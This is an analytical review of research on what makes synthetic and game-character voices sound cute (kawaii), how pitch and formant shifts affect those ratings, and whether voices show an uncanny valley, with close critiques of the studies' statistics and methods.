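That protective feeling is central to the biological explanation of cuteness. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that people have an innate response to the features of young animals, such as a large head, big eyes and a round body. He called these features the *Kindchenschema*, or baby schema. Human infants need years of care, so adults who found such features endearing would have been more likely to keep their children alive.

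The psychologist Hiroshi Nittono built on this idea in 2016 with a two-layer model of kawaii. One layer is a biological response that people everywhere presumably share. The other is cultural, and in Japan it includes *amae*, a wish for others' love and acceptance, and *chizimi shikou*, a fondness for small things. In the model, a person perceives something with certain attributes, such as a smile or a round shape, as pretty or gentle, then judges it to be kawaii and has an emotional response, which can appear in their thoughts, behaviour or body. The cultural layer explains why cuteness doesn't need baby features. Japanese people in Nittono's research also found smiling elderly people kawaii.

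Researchers had applied the model almost entirely to things people see. Seaborn's group extended it to voices by adding perceived age, gender, fluency and humanlikeness. In the game-character study, Seaborn and colleagues hypothesised that the cutest voices would be high in anthropomorphism (their term for the humanlikeness rating) and low in artificiality.

This prediction does not follow from the two-layer model. Baby schema applies to puppies as much as to children, and even to objects. In Osaka University's *Discovered a new feature* (2026), people shown photographs of objects found those with more babyish features cuter. Seaborn and colleagues gave two other reasons for their prediction: a voice is itself a human feature, or at least an animal one, and their first study had already pointed to humanlikeness. Research on robots is mixed. Wang's review of 69 papers names anthropomorphism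 as a common source of cuteness, but it found that animal-like robots also did well. It also cites robot designers who counted low resemblance to a human among the features of kawaii design. Only eight of the 69 papers used sound.

### Voice assistants

In *Can Voice Assistants Sound Cute?*, Seaborn, Nam and colleagues (2023) had listeners rate younger- and older-sounding Japanese computer voices of the kind voice assistants use. The voices spoke three short sentences meaning "How are you? Thank you. I love you." The researchers started from the idea that people of any age can be cute, partly because smiling elders can seem cute, so they predicted that the age of the voice would not matter.

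Younger-sounding voices were cuter. The cutest voices also sounded girlish or gender-ambiguous (both feminine and masculine), and they were more fluent and more humanlike. The researchers used these findings for their first model of "kawaii vocalics", the qualities that make a voice sound cute.

Because the study was exploratory and only described existing voices, it could not separate these qualities. The voices that listeners found gender-ambiguous were also the young ones, so either quality could explain their cuteness, as Seaborn and colleagues acknowledge in the later game study. Fluency and humanlikeness are just as hard to separate in text-to-speech voices, since a system that stumbles over a phrase will be rated lower on both.

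### Eighteen game characters

The second study used the voices of video game characters. Seaborn and colleagues searched magazines, websites and social media for game voices that people called kawaii, but people were mostly writing about the voice actors, who are celebrities in Japan. So they chose characters generally known as kawaii, added some that they felt were missing, and cut clips of about eight seconds without background music. The 157 listeners heard these clips without pictures. Nine of the 18 voices met both of the researchers' criteria for kawaii (one for the mean, one for the median), three met only one, and six met neither.

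Voices rated more humanlike tended to be rated cuter (tau-b .356) and less artificial (−.725). More fluent voices tended to be rated more humanlike (.571) and less artificial (−.480). The researchers report no other correlations among the four ratings, so neither artificiality nor fluency correlated significantly with cuteness. They still accepted the hypothesis that the cutest voices were the most fluent, the most humanlike and the least artificial. The correlations directly support only the claim about humanlikeness.

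Artificiality may well have been related to cuteness and narrowly missed statistical significance. Seaborn and colleagues probably calculated the correlations from the average ratings of the 18 voices. With all 2,826 individual ratings, even a correlation of .03 would have been significant, and it is hard to believe that the true relationship was weaker than that. With 18 averages, a correlation needs to reach about .35, which the .356 for humanlikeness just does. If artificiality were related to cuteness only because it is nearly the opposite of humanlikeness, its correlation with cuteness should be about −.32 (assuming roughly bell-shaped ratings), just short of significance. So the lack of a significant correlation for artificiality isn't much evidence against the hypothesis, but the .356 isn't strong evidence for it either.

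Age and gender gave clearer differences. The researchers put each voice in the age and gender group that listeners chose most often:

| Heard as | Characters | Average kawaii rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine child | Barbara, QiQi, Toadette | 3.8 |
| Feminine teenager | Edea, Peach, Ashley | 3.8 |
| Feminine adult | Ayaka, Zelda | 3.7 |
| Ambiguous child | Pikachu, Kirby, Jigglypuff, Baby Bowser, Inkling Girl | 3.4 |
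| Ambiguous baby | Yoshi | 3.4 |
| Masculine child | Young Link, Toad | 3.0 |
| Ageless, neither feminine nor masculine | Luma, Shizue | 2.7 |

Seaborn and colleagues concluded that cuteness depends on sounding young, but the table gives little support for that. Among the feminine voices, children, teenagers and adults scored almost the same, with no significant differences. Across all voices, adults (3.7) scored higher than children (3.5) and babies (3.4), because both adult voices were feminine while the children's were a mixture. None of the voices sounded middle-aged or old, so the study couldn't show whether an old voice sounds less cute.

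Gender made more difference. Among the voices that listeners heard as children, feminine ones averaged 3.8, ambiguous ones 3.4 and masculine ones 3.0. But these groups are very small. The masculine score comes from two voices, as does the low score for voices that sounded neither feminine nor masculine. The latter two belong to Luma, a star-shaped creature, and Shizue, a dog. Their clips contained gibberish or bursts of sound instead of words, so their low scores could have as much to do with the missing words as with gender.

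The same overlap weakens the humanlikeness result. Seven of the nine voices that met the criteria for kawaii belong to characters who look like girls or young women. These voices probably sound human, feminine and fluent. If listeners find young women's voices cute, their ratings would show a correlation between humanlikeness and cuteness even if sounding human made no difference.

The other two are Pikachu and Kirby, a round pink creature. Pikachu's average of 4.2 equalled that of Barbara, a girl in the game *Genshin Impact*, although its vocabulary is little more than "pika pika". A voice evidently doesn't need to sound like a person speaking a language to be as cute as the cutest human character. However, a human actor can perform a creature's voice, and the published table lists cuteness, age and gender for each character but not humanlikeness. The tie shows that a non-human character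 can be extremely cute, but it doesn't show how humanlike Pikachu sounded to listeners.

Pikachu's entry in that table is also inconsistent. It lists 97% of listeners as hearing the voice as gender-ambiguous, but the median next to it is the table's code for feminine voices, and both numbers are identical to those for Barbara on the line above. One of the entries is probably a copying error. This matters because Pikachu has by far the highest score in the ambiguous group, and without it the ambiguous children average only about 3.2.

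Listeners may also have recognised some of the characters. The researchers did not ask, but more than half of the listeners played games at least several times a week. Someone who has found Pikachu cute since childhood is likely to rate the voice highly whatever it sounds like. But recognition can't explain the whole ranking. Shizue (Isabelle in the English version of *Animal Crossing*) was included because of her cute reputation but received the lowest rating, 2.6.

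### Three semitones higher

To find out what makes a voice cute, it helps to change the voice and keep the speaker and words the same. Mandai, Seaborn and colleagues (2025), in *Super Kawaii Vocalics*, did this by shifting F0 and the first three formants (F1, F2 and F3) by three semitones. A semitone is the step from one piano key to the next. Twelve of them make an octave, which doubles the frequency, so each semitone multiplies the frequency by the twelfth root of two. Three semitones multiply it by

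$$2^{3/12} \approx 1.19$$

Shifting a voice with an F0 of 200 Hz up by three semitones raises it to about 238 Hz. Shifting it down by three semitones divides the F0 by the same factor, which gives about 168 Hz. Adding the same 38 Hz to a man's voice at 100 Hz would raise it by more than five semitones.

Raising the formants by the same factor makes the speaker sound smaller, because formants that are 19% higher imitate a vocal tract about 16% shorter. An adult's 17 cm vocal tract would sound a little over 14 cm long.

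Mandai and colleagues began with five Japanese text-to-speech voices: a young woman, a girl, a boy, a grandmother and a grandfather. They made four altered versions of each voice, raising both pitch and formants in one, lowering both in another, and shifting only the formants in the other two. They hired 50 people online, 39 of them men, to rate all 25 clips, including the originals, from 1 to 7.

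Cuteness correlated with F0 at .89 and with the first formant at .74, but not significantly with the second or third formant. Listeners also heard voices with a higher F0 or a higher first formant as younger (the correlations with perceived age were −.72 and −.85, respectively). These results fit the baby schema explanation, in which a high voice from a short vocal tract sounds like a child and people find children cute.

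Much of the .89 probably comes from differences between the five speakers, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that raising a voice's pitch makes it cuter. A grandfather has a low voice and a girl has a high one, and listeners will find the girl cuter whether or not anyone has edited the recordings. The effect of editing shows up only in comparisons between clips of the same speaker. The girl's voice, Sayo, averaged 4.4 both before and after the shift. Raising the pitch worked better for the boy's voice, Kenshin, which reached 4.6, the highest of all, though its original version was not among those the researchers counted as cute.

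The test also can't show how much pitch contributes on its own, because the formants moved along with the pitch in the clips that Mandai and colleagues used for the F0 correlation. They tested only the formants separately. The young woman had the highest-pitched voice of the five speakers, but the researchers did not list any version of her voice as kawaii in this survey, so a high voice is evidently not enough to sound kawaii.

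Gender had no meaningful correlation with cuteness among the five synthetic voices, which surprised the researchers because kawaii is stereotyped as girlish. Among the game characters, gender mattered and age did not. The choice of voices may explain the difference. The synthetic speakers ranged from a child to a grandfather, so age could have a large effect. In a later survey, with the pitch raised, the grandmother averaged about 2 for cuteness and the grandfather 1.8, against 3.2 to 3.6 for the younger speakers. The game characters all sounded young or ageless, so gender was the more obvious difference among them. Sounding old probably makes a voice less cute, and sounding feminine probably helps among young voices, but five speakers and 18 characters are too few to say much more.

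### A test with humanlikeness changed

Editing voices by hand takes time, so the researchers tested whether two programs, Legacy-STRAIGHT and WORLD, could do it automatically. They raised the pitch of the same five voices by three semitones, by hand and with each program, and had listeners compare the results. No voice was significantly cuter with one method than with another.

One result from this survey bears on humanlikeness, although the researchers weren't testing for it. The young woman's voice averaged 2.4 for humanlikeness with one method and 2.8 with another, a statistically significant difference, while her cuteness ratings were 3.3, 3.4 and 3.4. The same speaker, with the same words and intended pitch, sounded noticeably more human but not noticeably cuter. If humanlikeness had a strong effect on cuteness, there should have been at least a small rise. But this is only one voice,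 and a difference of 0.4 is not large. It may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many ratings.

It is also unclear how many people took part in this survey. The project overview lists 261, but the participant description and the statistical tests give 50. The project's stated total of 512 people adds up only if this survey had 261. If it had 50, it could easily have missed real differences in cuteness between the methods, which would weaken the researchers' conclusion that the programs can replace manual editing.

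Sayo's raised voice also averaged 4.4 in the first survey and only 3.3 in the second, but it was probably as cute as before. A simpler explanation for the drop is that the first survey used a seven-point scale and the second a five-point scale, as the earlier studies had. Both averages are about 57% of the way up those scales. The paper describes only a seven-point scale, but the much smaller spread of the later ratings also suggests a five-point one. Mandai and colleagues suggest that the methods estimate frequencies slightly differently, but that can't explain a drop in the manually edited version, which they made in the same way both times.

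### When game characters get higher voices

The researchers next used the WORLD program to apply the same three-semitone shift to the voices of the 18 game characters. They compared ratings from 150 new listeners with the original ratings from 2023. The shifted voices were rated less cute on average, at 3.30 compared with 3.44. The difference was statistically significant but small, about a seventh of a standard deviation, and in the opposite direction from the prediction.

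Eleven of the 18 characters became less cute, five became cuter and two stayed the same. These are some of the larger and smaller changes:

| Character | Original voice | Raised by three semitones |
|---|---|---|
| Barbara | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Pikachu | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Ayaka | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Edea | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Ashley | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toadette | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Luma | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Shizue | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The ratings don't fit very well with Mandai and colleagues' suggestion that voice actors and studios may already have made these voices as cute as they can be. If that were right, the voices that were not cute to begin with should have had room to improve. But the nine that had not met the criteria for kawaii in 2023 lost about 0.11 points on average, compared with about 0.16 for the nine that had. Luma started near the bottom and still fell by 0.4.

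The researchers' other explanation, that some of the voices may have become uncanny, is more convincing. Many of the game voices already had echoes, vibrato or filters, and WORLD added noise when it processed them. The researchers think that Kirby and Baby Bowser may have sounded filtered. If so, this would be some evidence that cuteness falls when a voice sounds less natural. Checking this would require knowing whether the characters that lost the most cuteness also lost the most humanlikeness, but the researchers tested the before-and-after difference only for cuteness. They also can't say whether the shift made the characters sound younger. Their age and gender percentages for the shifted voices are identical to those from 2023 for all 18 characters. That would be impossible with a new group of listeners, so the researchers must have reused the old figures.

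Because of these problems, Mandai and colleagues went back to manual editing for the last phase and tried smaller steps. They raised each game voice by one, two and three semitones, and 51 people rated the results and the originals. The paper seems to contradict itself about the effect. Cuteness correlated negatively with F0 (−.58) and with the first formant (−.69), which the researchers took to mean that raising the voices had made them less cute. But in the table that compares the versions directly, every raised version is marked as cuter, on average, than the original.

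Both can be true. The correlations are based on 72 clips, four for each of 18 characters, and the characters differ from one another much more than a three-semitone shift changes any of them. If the squeaky creatures in the set were less cute than the young women, cuteness would fall as pitch rises across the 72 clips, even if raising the pitch of each voice made it a little cuter. Mixing differences between speakers with the effects of editing one speaker may also have inflated the .89 for the synthetic voices.

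The ratings for individual characters also agree with the previous phase, which used different listeners and software. In the last phase, Toad, Ayaka and Peach became cuter when raised by three semitones. In the previous phase, Toad and Ayaka had gained 0.1 and Peach had stayed the same. Edea and Pikachu became less cute when the shift went from two semitones to three, and both had lost 0.3 in the previous phase. A higher voice therefore seems likely to make some characters cuter and others less cute. It is much less certain that the game voices became cuter overall, since they became less cute in the previous phase.

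Readers can't tell from the paper how large these gains were, because it lists effect sizes as high as 45 for a measure that can't exceed 1. The listed numbers are the test statistic divided by the number of ratings, which doesn't measure the size of an effect. The researchers also compared every pair of versions for every character. Of these comparisons, which numbered over a hundred, 14 came out significant, and about five would have done so by chance. The abstract says that the team found "sweet spots" for cuteness, but the discussion of this phase says that they found none among the game voices.

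### Cute, human or just likeable?

The phase with 150 listeners also produced the most detailed figures on cuteness and humanlikeness. These are rank correlations between the kawaii rating and the other ratings:

| Rating | Correlation with kawaii |
|---|---|
| Favourable | .74 |
| Trustworthy | .61 |
| Humanlike | .52 |
| Excited | .46 |
| Fun | .42 |
| Familiar | .22 |
| Angry | −.20 |
| Age | −.32 |
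| Machine-like | −.39 |

The −.39 is a direct correlation between cuteness and sounding like a machine, which the 2023 study lacked. Squaring the correlations shows that machine-likeness shares about 15% of the variation in ranked cuteness, compared with about 27% for humanlikeness.

The .52 is a Spearman correlation and the .356 from 2023 is a Kendall correlation, so the higher number doesn't show that the link between humanlikeness and cuteness became stronger. With roughly bell-shaped ratings, a Kendall value of .356 corresponds to a Spearman value of about .51, which makes the two results almost the same. The comparison is only approximate if one result is based on averages and the other on individual ratings. The results are also not independent confirmations, since both studies used the same 18 characters and the second only raised their voices.

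Mandai and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much each rating adds to cuteness when the others stay the same. They used generalised estimating equations, which account for the correlation between ratings from the same listener. An extra point for "favourable" went with 0.51 more points of cuteness, compared with 0.19 for humanlikeness, 0.14 for familiarity, 0.13 for trustworthiness and 0.09 for excitement. If a listener gives one voice two more points for humanlikeness than another and rates them equally on the other four scales, the model predicts that the more humanlike voice will be rated about 0.4 points cuter.

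Humanlikeness was still related to cuteness after controlling for general approval, though much more weakly than approval was. In the Potsdam regressions, by contrast, sounding human added nothing to liking once pleasantness and trustworthiness were in the model. If sounding human raises a voice's "favourable" rating, the cuteness regression attributes some of the effect of humanlikeness to approval, and 0.19 is too low. If listeners give high marks for everything to a voice they like, which psychologists call a halo effect, 0.19 is too high. The ratings alone don't show which is the case.

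Listeners who found a voice more familiar also found it slightly cuter, so some of Pikachu's score may well reflect affection for the character. The correlation was only .22, so that affection is unlikely to account for most of the score.

The larger problem for designers of synthetic voices is that both the .356 and the .52 come from game characters, whose voices are recorded performances that studios have edited. A "machine-like" rating could mean that a voice has an echo or belongs to a star, whereas a flat text-to-speech voice is machine-like in a different way. The evidence on synthetic voices is the small study of voice assistants and the five speakers that Mandai and colleagues edited. In the survey with the three editing methods, humanlikeness varied between versions of only one of those speakers, and her cuteness barely changed.

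### Does this apply outside Japan?

All the listeners in the three studies lived in Japan, and in the 2025 project the 50 people in the first survey and the 51 in the last were mostly middle-aged men. In Wang's review of research on kawaii technology, 44 of the 69 papers had only Japanese participants. The two-layer model treats culture as a separate layer, so results from one country might not carry over to others. Mandai and colleagues suggest testing listeners outside Japan next.

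Osaka University compared how people in Japan and the United States rated pictures of objects, asking the first group how kawaii each object looked and the second how cute it looked. Both groups gave higher scores to babyish objects and slightly higher scores to objects that someone was touching. This supports the idea that the biological layer is shared. The object itself was the same with or without the touch, so part of its cuteness came from the situation. A voice could similarly sound cuter coming from a toy than from a bank's telephone menu, but listeners in the three voice studies heard only short clips without that kind of context.

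AIP Publishing's *What Makes 'Aegyo' Speech So Cute?* (2026) describes an experiment by Ji-eun Kim and Volker Dellwo on aegyo, a playful, childlike manner that Korean adults put on to win affection. Men and women aged 25 to 31 read sentences with and without aegyo, and they raised their first formant when they used it. This suggests that they were imitating a shorter vocal tract, which made them sound smaller and younger.

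The first formant was also the one associated with cuteness when Mandai and colleagues changed only the formants, so two methods in two languages point to the same acoustic feature. The Korean experiment measured what speakers do when they want to sound cute, but not whether listeners find them cuter. It is still a useful comparison for the question of humanlikeness because its speakers were all human. They could try to sound cuter by sounding more like a child, without needing to sound more human.

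The kawaii ratings are a further reason for caution. Each study measured cuteness with a single item, because nobody had validated a questionnaire for it, so researchers can't tell whether a listener who agrees that a voice is kawaii means adorable, pretty or a little pitiful. Seaborn's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a validated questionnaire from 2025 for impressions of computer voices in general, the Voice Experience Inventory, but Mandai and colleagues, writing in the same year, still considered a validated measure of kawaii out of reach. If humanlikeness makes a voice prettier but less pitiful, a single kawaii rating would mix the two effects and could make the relation look weaker than it is for either.

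## Is there an uncanny valley for voices?

Mandai and colleagues suspected that some game characters became less cute because the raised pitch had made them uncanny. Their suspicion comes from an old idea in robotics that people like a machine more as it becomes more humanlike, until it is almost human and they find it creepy. They like it again only if the likeness becomes complete. If voices work this way, the older experiments are a poor guide to the newest systems, which are at about the level of humanlikeness where liking should drop.

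*Deviation from typical organic voices best explains a vocal uncanny valley* (Diel and Lewis, 2024) did find a drop of this kind, but the voices at the bottom of it belonged to people with voice disorders or came from recordings that the researchers had heavily distorted. Text-to-speech voices did not show the drop. The evidence that a synthetic voice can become creepier by sounding more human is still thin, though hardly anyone has looked for it with current voices.

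### Mori's curve

Masahiro Mori, then a robotics professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, described the drop in a 1970 essay for an obscure Japanese journal and named it *bukimi no tani*. The English phrase "uncanny valley" first appeared in a 1978 book on robots by Jasia Reichardt, according to *An Uncanny Mind* (Kageki, 2012). *The Uncanny Valley* (Mori, 2012) is the first English translation of the essay that Mori reviewed and authorised.

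Mori drew a graph of affinity, roughly the warmth people feel towards a thing, against human likeness. An industrial robot is near the origin, a toy robot is halfway up the first hill, a realistic prosthetic hand is near the bottom of the valley, and a healthy person is on the far peak. He supported the curve with examples like these and offered no measurements.

Mori wrote nothing about voices. Others extended his idea to them, and his example of a prosthetic hand allows two versions of the prediction. In the first, affinity depends only on resemblance, so a voice that sounds 80% human would be less pleasant than one that sounds 50% human, even if the listener knows from the start that both are synthetic. In the second, the effect depends on discovery. Mori's hand becomes eerie when someone who took it for real shakes it and finds it cold and limp, and a voice would likewise become eerie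 when a listener who took it for a person learns that it is synthetic.

Rating experiments mostly test the resemblance version. A blind study of 1,326 weekly radio listeners, which Coats (2026) reported in *Study* for the trade site Radio Ink, is relevant to the discovery version. AI and human voice-overs scored nearly the same until listeners learned which was which, and then reactions diverged. This is compatible with Mori's example of the prosthetic hand, but listeners may simply object to radio stations replacing people.

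Mori also thought that movement deepens the valley. One robot at the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka had 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face, and its smile turned creepy at half speed. Speech unfolds in time, so by analogy a voice with slightly wrong timing might be worse than one with a slightly wrong tone. To explain the valley, Mori pointed to corpses and suspected an instinct for self-preservation. He advised designers to stop at the first peak, with a moderate human likeness. MacDorman (2025), in *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley*, adds that in Mori's view androids can never become indistinguishable from people, so they can't fully climb the far side.

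The uncanny valley has become much more popular than the evidence justifies. *No Place for Robots*, a critique of Mori's essay, argues that the idea has acquired an almost "natural-law"-like status after appearing in more than ten thousand English-language articles and chapters. Voice research also tends to take it for granted. *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) treats it as accepted that the valley applies to voices, and cites *A New Uncanny Valley?* (Do, McMahan and Wisniewski, 2022) for the discomfort that nearly human speech can cause. In that study, 79 people judged a virtual human that spoke with older text-to-speech, neural text-to-speech or recorded human speech. About 26 people judged each kind of speech, and the character had a body, so a poor result for the neural voice could come from a mismatch between the voice and the body.

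### Why earlier experiments may have missed it

Experiments with voices alone had found that liking rises, or eeriness falls, as humanlikeness goes up. Diel and Lewis give four possible reasons:

- There is no valley for voices.
- The voices covered a wide enough range, but none of them happened to fall into the valley.
- The voices stopped short of the valley.
- The worst voices were already at the bottom of the valley, so researchers saw only the climb out of it.

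If synthetic voices have not yet reached the uncanny valley, better technology could push them into it. Designers can ignore the valley if voices have already crossed it or if it doesn't exist.

The older experiments could easily have missed a dip. In the Linz experiment and in *The Human Takes It All*, no voice fell between the best synthetic one and the human speaker, who was far ahead. Baird and colleagues came closest to filling this gap, but they had no voices between their hybrids and the real man. A straight line drawn across such a gap looks the same whether or not there is a valley inside it. The fourth reason is less plausible for Baird's voices, because the rule-based ones scored only about 5% of the way up the scale, far too low for something almost human.

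In an earlier study, Romportl (2014) had 30 volunteers talk with only two synthetic voices, which differed in naturalness. The study used a "Wizard-of-Oz" set-up, where a hidden person plays the part of the computer. Romportl concluded that users' enthusiasm for new technology can probably cancel an uncanny valley and even reverse it. However, comparing two voices can show which one people prefer but not the shape of a curve.

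### Patients, cats and Microsoft Sam

Diel and Lewis suspected that earlier researchers had left out the voices most likely to sound uncanny. Nearly all of them had used only synthetic voices and ordinary human ones. For their first experiment they added human voices with something wrong with them, and cat sounds for comparison:

| Group | Sounds | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 10 | Healthy speakers |
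| Pathological | 15 | Speakers with severe voice disorders, such as paralysis or swelling of the vocal folds |
| Distorted | 10 | The typical voices after software had altered their F0 |
| Synthetic | 15 | Eleven text-to-speech voices and four mechanical sounds, two of them from the Star Wars robot R2-D2 |
| Cat | 10 | Ordinary meows |
| Distorted cat | 10 | The same meows after the same alteration |

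Except for the mechanical and cat sounds, every clip contained the same two sentences, one about a blue spot on a key and one about a person hitting someone.

Diel and Lewis write that they distorted voices by multiplying F0 by 1,000, but this can't be right, since it would turn a 200 Hz voice into a 200,000 Hz one, about ten times the highest frequency people can hear. They also describe an increase of 1,000 in the second experiment, so they may have added 1,000 Hz instead. Either way, the distortion was far more extreme than the slight flaws of a good text-to-speech voice.

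Fifty psychology students at Cardiff University, 19 years old on average, rated each sound from 0 to 100 on three scales: how eerie or uncanny, how strange or weird, and how humanlike or realistic it was. Diel and Lewis combined the first two into an uncanniness score. The students also sorted every sound except the cat sounds into humanlike or not, as quickly and accurately as they could.

Including "strange" in the score makes the result harder to interpret. A distorted voice is strange by definition, so it will get a fairly high uncanniness score even from a listener who doesn't find it creepy at all. Diel and Lewis acknowledge that the two words mean different things, but argue that the uncanny valley involves both.

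Distortion made both human voices and cat sounds much more uncanny, but the effect was larger for human voices (d = 3.43) than for cat sounds (d = 2.16). Here d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large. Diel and Lewis had predicted the larger effect for human voices because listeners depend on small details of these voices for information about the message and the speaker, so they should be better at noticing when something is off, and dislike it more.

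But distortion may have affected the human voices more because they started out less uncanny. Before distortion, the meows were more uncanny than the human voices by 1.39 standard deviations. After distortion, the two were about equally uncanny, with a nonsignificant difference of 0.12. The difference shrank by 1.27, which is exactly how much larger the effect of distortion was on human voices (3.43 − 2.16). Diel and Lewis acknowledge that the meows may have had less room to get worse. They also point out that distortion makes words harder to understand, which doesn't apply to meows.

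### One valley or two slopes?

To look for a valley, Diel and Lewis left out the cats and fitted curves that predict uncanniness $u$ from humanlikeness $h$. A straight line can't bend, and a quadratic curve can turn only once. A hill followed by a valley needs two turns, so the simplest suitable curve is a cubic:

$$u = a + bh + ch^2 + dh^3$$

The cubic fitted significantly better than either alternative. This doesn't prove there is a valley, because a cubic has two turning points only when $c^2 > 3bd$. Otherwise it flattens in the middle and continues in the same direction. So Diel and Lewis also checked the plotted curve. The uncertainty bands around its low points did not overlap with those around its high points, which suggests the dips are real.

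The plot had two dips, one for the distorted voices and one for the pathological voices. Without the distorted voices, it would look much like Mori's graph, with mechanical sounds at the low end, text-to-speech on the first peak, pathological voices in the valley and healthy voices on the second peak.

Diel and Lewis then removed both kinds of deviating voice, and the dips disappeared. They conclude that synthetic and typical voices form a single trend, with uncanniness falling as humanlikeness rises. The plot supports this, but none of the three terms in the equation, including the linear one, was significant for these 25 sounds. The synthetic voices also formed two clusters, one close to the healthy speakers and one far below them, so there were few sounds in between that could reveal a dip.

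Their explanation for the valley is that it consists of two slopes on one graph. Suppose that the eeriness of a plainly artificial sound is 50 − 0.4$h$, and that of a voice that listeners hear as a living person is 120 − 1.1$h$. These numbers are invented, but they show how it works:

| Sound | Humanlikeness | Calculation | Eeriness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical sound | 10 | 50 − 0.4 × 10 | 46 |
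| Text-to-speech voice | 50 | 50 − 0.4 × 50 | 30 |
| Patient with a voice disorder | 60 | 120 − 1.1 × 60 | 54 |
| Healthy speaker | 100 | 120 − 1.1 × 100 | 10 |

On each of the two slopes, a more humanlike sound is always less eerie. Overall, eeriness falls, jumps and falls again, as in an uncanny valley, but the jump happens only because the patient is on the steeper slope.

On this account, a synthetic voice becomes eerie only if listeners hear it as a living person with something wrong. Diel and Lewis are optimistic because a voice has to be noticeably distorted to sound uncanny, and modern systems avoid that fairly easily. But their theory also gives a reason to worry, since a voice clone that passes for a person would move to the steep slope, where each remaining flaw adds more eeriness than it would in an obvious machine. Better technology would remove flaws but make the remaining ones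 matter more, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### Why a voice sounds eerie

Researchers disagree about what causes the eerie feeling. Diel and Lewis favour the deviation account, in which a voice is eerie because it departs from a familiar pattern, and sounds eerier the better the listener knows that pattern. The main rival is the categorisation account, in which a voice is eerie because the listener can't decide whether it is human and finds the conflict or effort unpleasant.

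The two explanations make different predictions about the patients' voices, which are plainly human and so should be easy to categorise, but deviate a great deal from typical voices. Listeners sorted them at least as consistently as the healthy or synthetic voices, and rated them much more uncanny than both. This is good evidence that a voice can be eerie without being hard to categorise. Difficulty may still contribute, since the distorted voices were both uncanny and hard to categorise.

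Diel and Lewis also tested the categorisation account across all the voices. Neither the time listeners took to sort a voice nor their disagreement about it predicted its uncanniness. However, the 95% confidence interval for disagreement is so wide that, on the 100-point scale, a voice that split listeners evenly could be anywhere from about 50 points less uncanny to about 50 points more uncanny than one they all agreed on. The patients are therefore much better evidence against the categorisation account than the null result for disagreement.

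One of the Watson voices is also a problem for the categorisation account. Listeners rated it about as humanlike as the typical speakers, but classified it as human in only 53% of their quick decisions. It was about as ambiguous as a voice can be, yet Diel and Lewis count it among the voices that may have got past the valley.

The deviation account also has a difficulty, since it does not predict a valley by itself. Lavan and colleagues describe a recent framework that defines naturalness as closeness to a prototypical human voice. If eeriness depended only on distance from that prototype, it would fall steadily as voices became more humanlike, and a 1970s synthesiser would be among the eeriest voices. To predict a valley, the account needs the added claim that people judge deviations more strictly in voices they hear as human. Diel and Lewis tried to test that claim in their second experiment.

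Thirty-five students, 34 of them women, rated healthy, pathological, distorted and synthetic voices. This time the distortion came in four strengths and the disorders in four grades of severity. Listeners rated how uncanny, humanlike, organic and animate each voice seemed, and how much it seemed to have a mind. Diel and Lewis expected each of the last three qualities to change the effect of humanlikeness on uncanniness. They reasoned that organicness would matter because people avoid signs of disease, and only living things can infect them.

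All three changed the effect. The more organic or animate a voice seemed, the more steeply its uncanniness fell as it became more humanlike, as the theory requires. Perceived mind had the opposite effect, although the paper's discussion treats the three alike. Distorted voices were much more uncanny than synthetic ones but seemed to have no more mind or animacy, which counts against another theory, that people find it creepy to attribute a mind to a machine.

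Diel and Lewis conclude that two slopes explain the ratings better than a curve. Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds:

- They compared the slopes with a quadratic curve, which can't form a hill followed by a valley, and not with the cubic that had won in the first experiment.
- By their own figures, the quadratic curve explained 84% of the variation in uncanniness and the models with slopes only 62 to 65%. The test that favoured the slopes is designed for cases where one model is a special case of the other, which isn't true here.
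- Ratings of organicness and humanlikeness were highly correlated. If listeners give nearly the same number for both, multiplying the two is nearly the same as squaring humanlikeness, and the rival models become hard to tell apart.

The two-slope reading remains plausible, and it would explain why patients' voices and text-to-speech voices get such different reactions at similar levels of humanlikeness. *Social voice judgement is dyadic* (2026) gives some independent support to the deviation account. Acoustic typicality was the strongest predictor of social judgements of a voice, and the most typical voices got the best ratings. Ratings were also better when speaker and listener had similar personalities, especially for atypical voices, so deviation isn't equally off-putting to everyone.

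### Voices that never got close to human

In the other dedicated test, Ross and colleagues manipulated a single speaker's voice, so their stimuli varied more gradually than a set of patients, products and robot noises. But none of their voices averaged even 50% for humanlikeness, so the slight plateau they found in pleasantness is hard to interpret.

A plateau could be the top of Mori's first hill, just before the drop, or it could equally be a harmless levelling-off, where voices that are already pleasant enough gain little from sounding more human. The two would look different only further up the scale, and Ross and colleagues' set of voices stops before that point, which is the third of the four reasons. They say their data can't support conclusions about an uncanny valley.

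More interestingly, their listeners rated the voices with reduced pitch variation about twice as highly for being "pleasant" and "friendly" as for being "like a human". This comparison is rough, because people may give any voice a higher rating for "pleasant" than for "like a human". But it suggests that a voice can be fairly well liked without sounding very human, which fits Mori's advice to aim for the first peak.

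Diel and Lewis had only a few voices near the human end, all from an earlier generation. Their synthetic group included Microsoft Sam, the robotic voice of old Windows computers, and an imitation of Stephen Hawking's speech synthesiser. The best were commercial voices from IBM and Microsoft. The university's ethics committee approved the experiment in October 2021, before the current wave of voice clones. The experiment therefore shows, at most, that the synthetic voices of about that time didn't fall into a valley.

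### Tests with current voices

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 use voices that are closer to human, but none measures eeriness across the whole range. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026) comes closest to reporting a valley. Listeners identified emotions in Mandarin speech from familiar and unfamiliar people and from AI clones of their voices. They recognised happiness, sadness and anger faster and more accurately in the human voices. They were unexpectedly slow to recognise fear in a familiar person's clone, which the researchers suggest may reflect the uncanny valley.

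That is weak evidence. The researchers had predicted that familiarity would either help listeners or create an uncanny effect, so almost any result would have fitted one of these predictions. The delay appeared for only one emotion, and a slow answer doesn't show that a listener felt eeriness. In the Cardiff data, the time listeners took to categorise a voice had no detectable relation to its uncanniness.

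*Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* reports nearly the reverse of an uncanny valley. In a valley, a nearly human voice should do worse on liking than on humanlikeness. Listeners instead chose the six synthetic systems over the human actors more often when asked whom they would rather talk to than when asked who sounded more human. The experiment had no plainly robotic voices, so it can't show whether those would have done even better.

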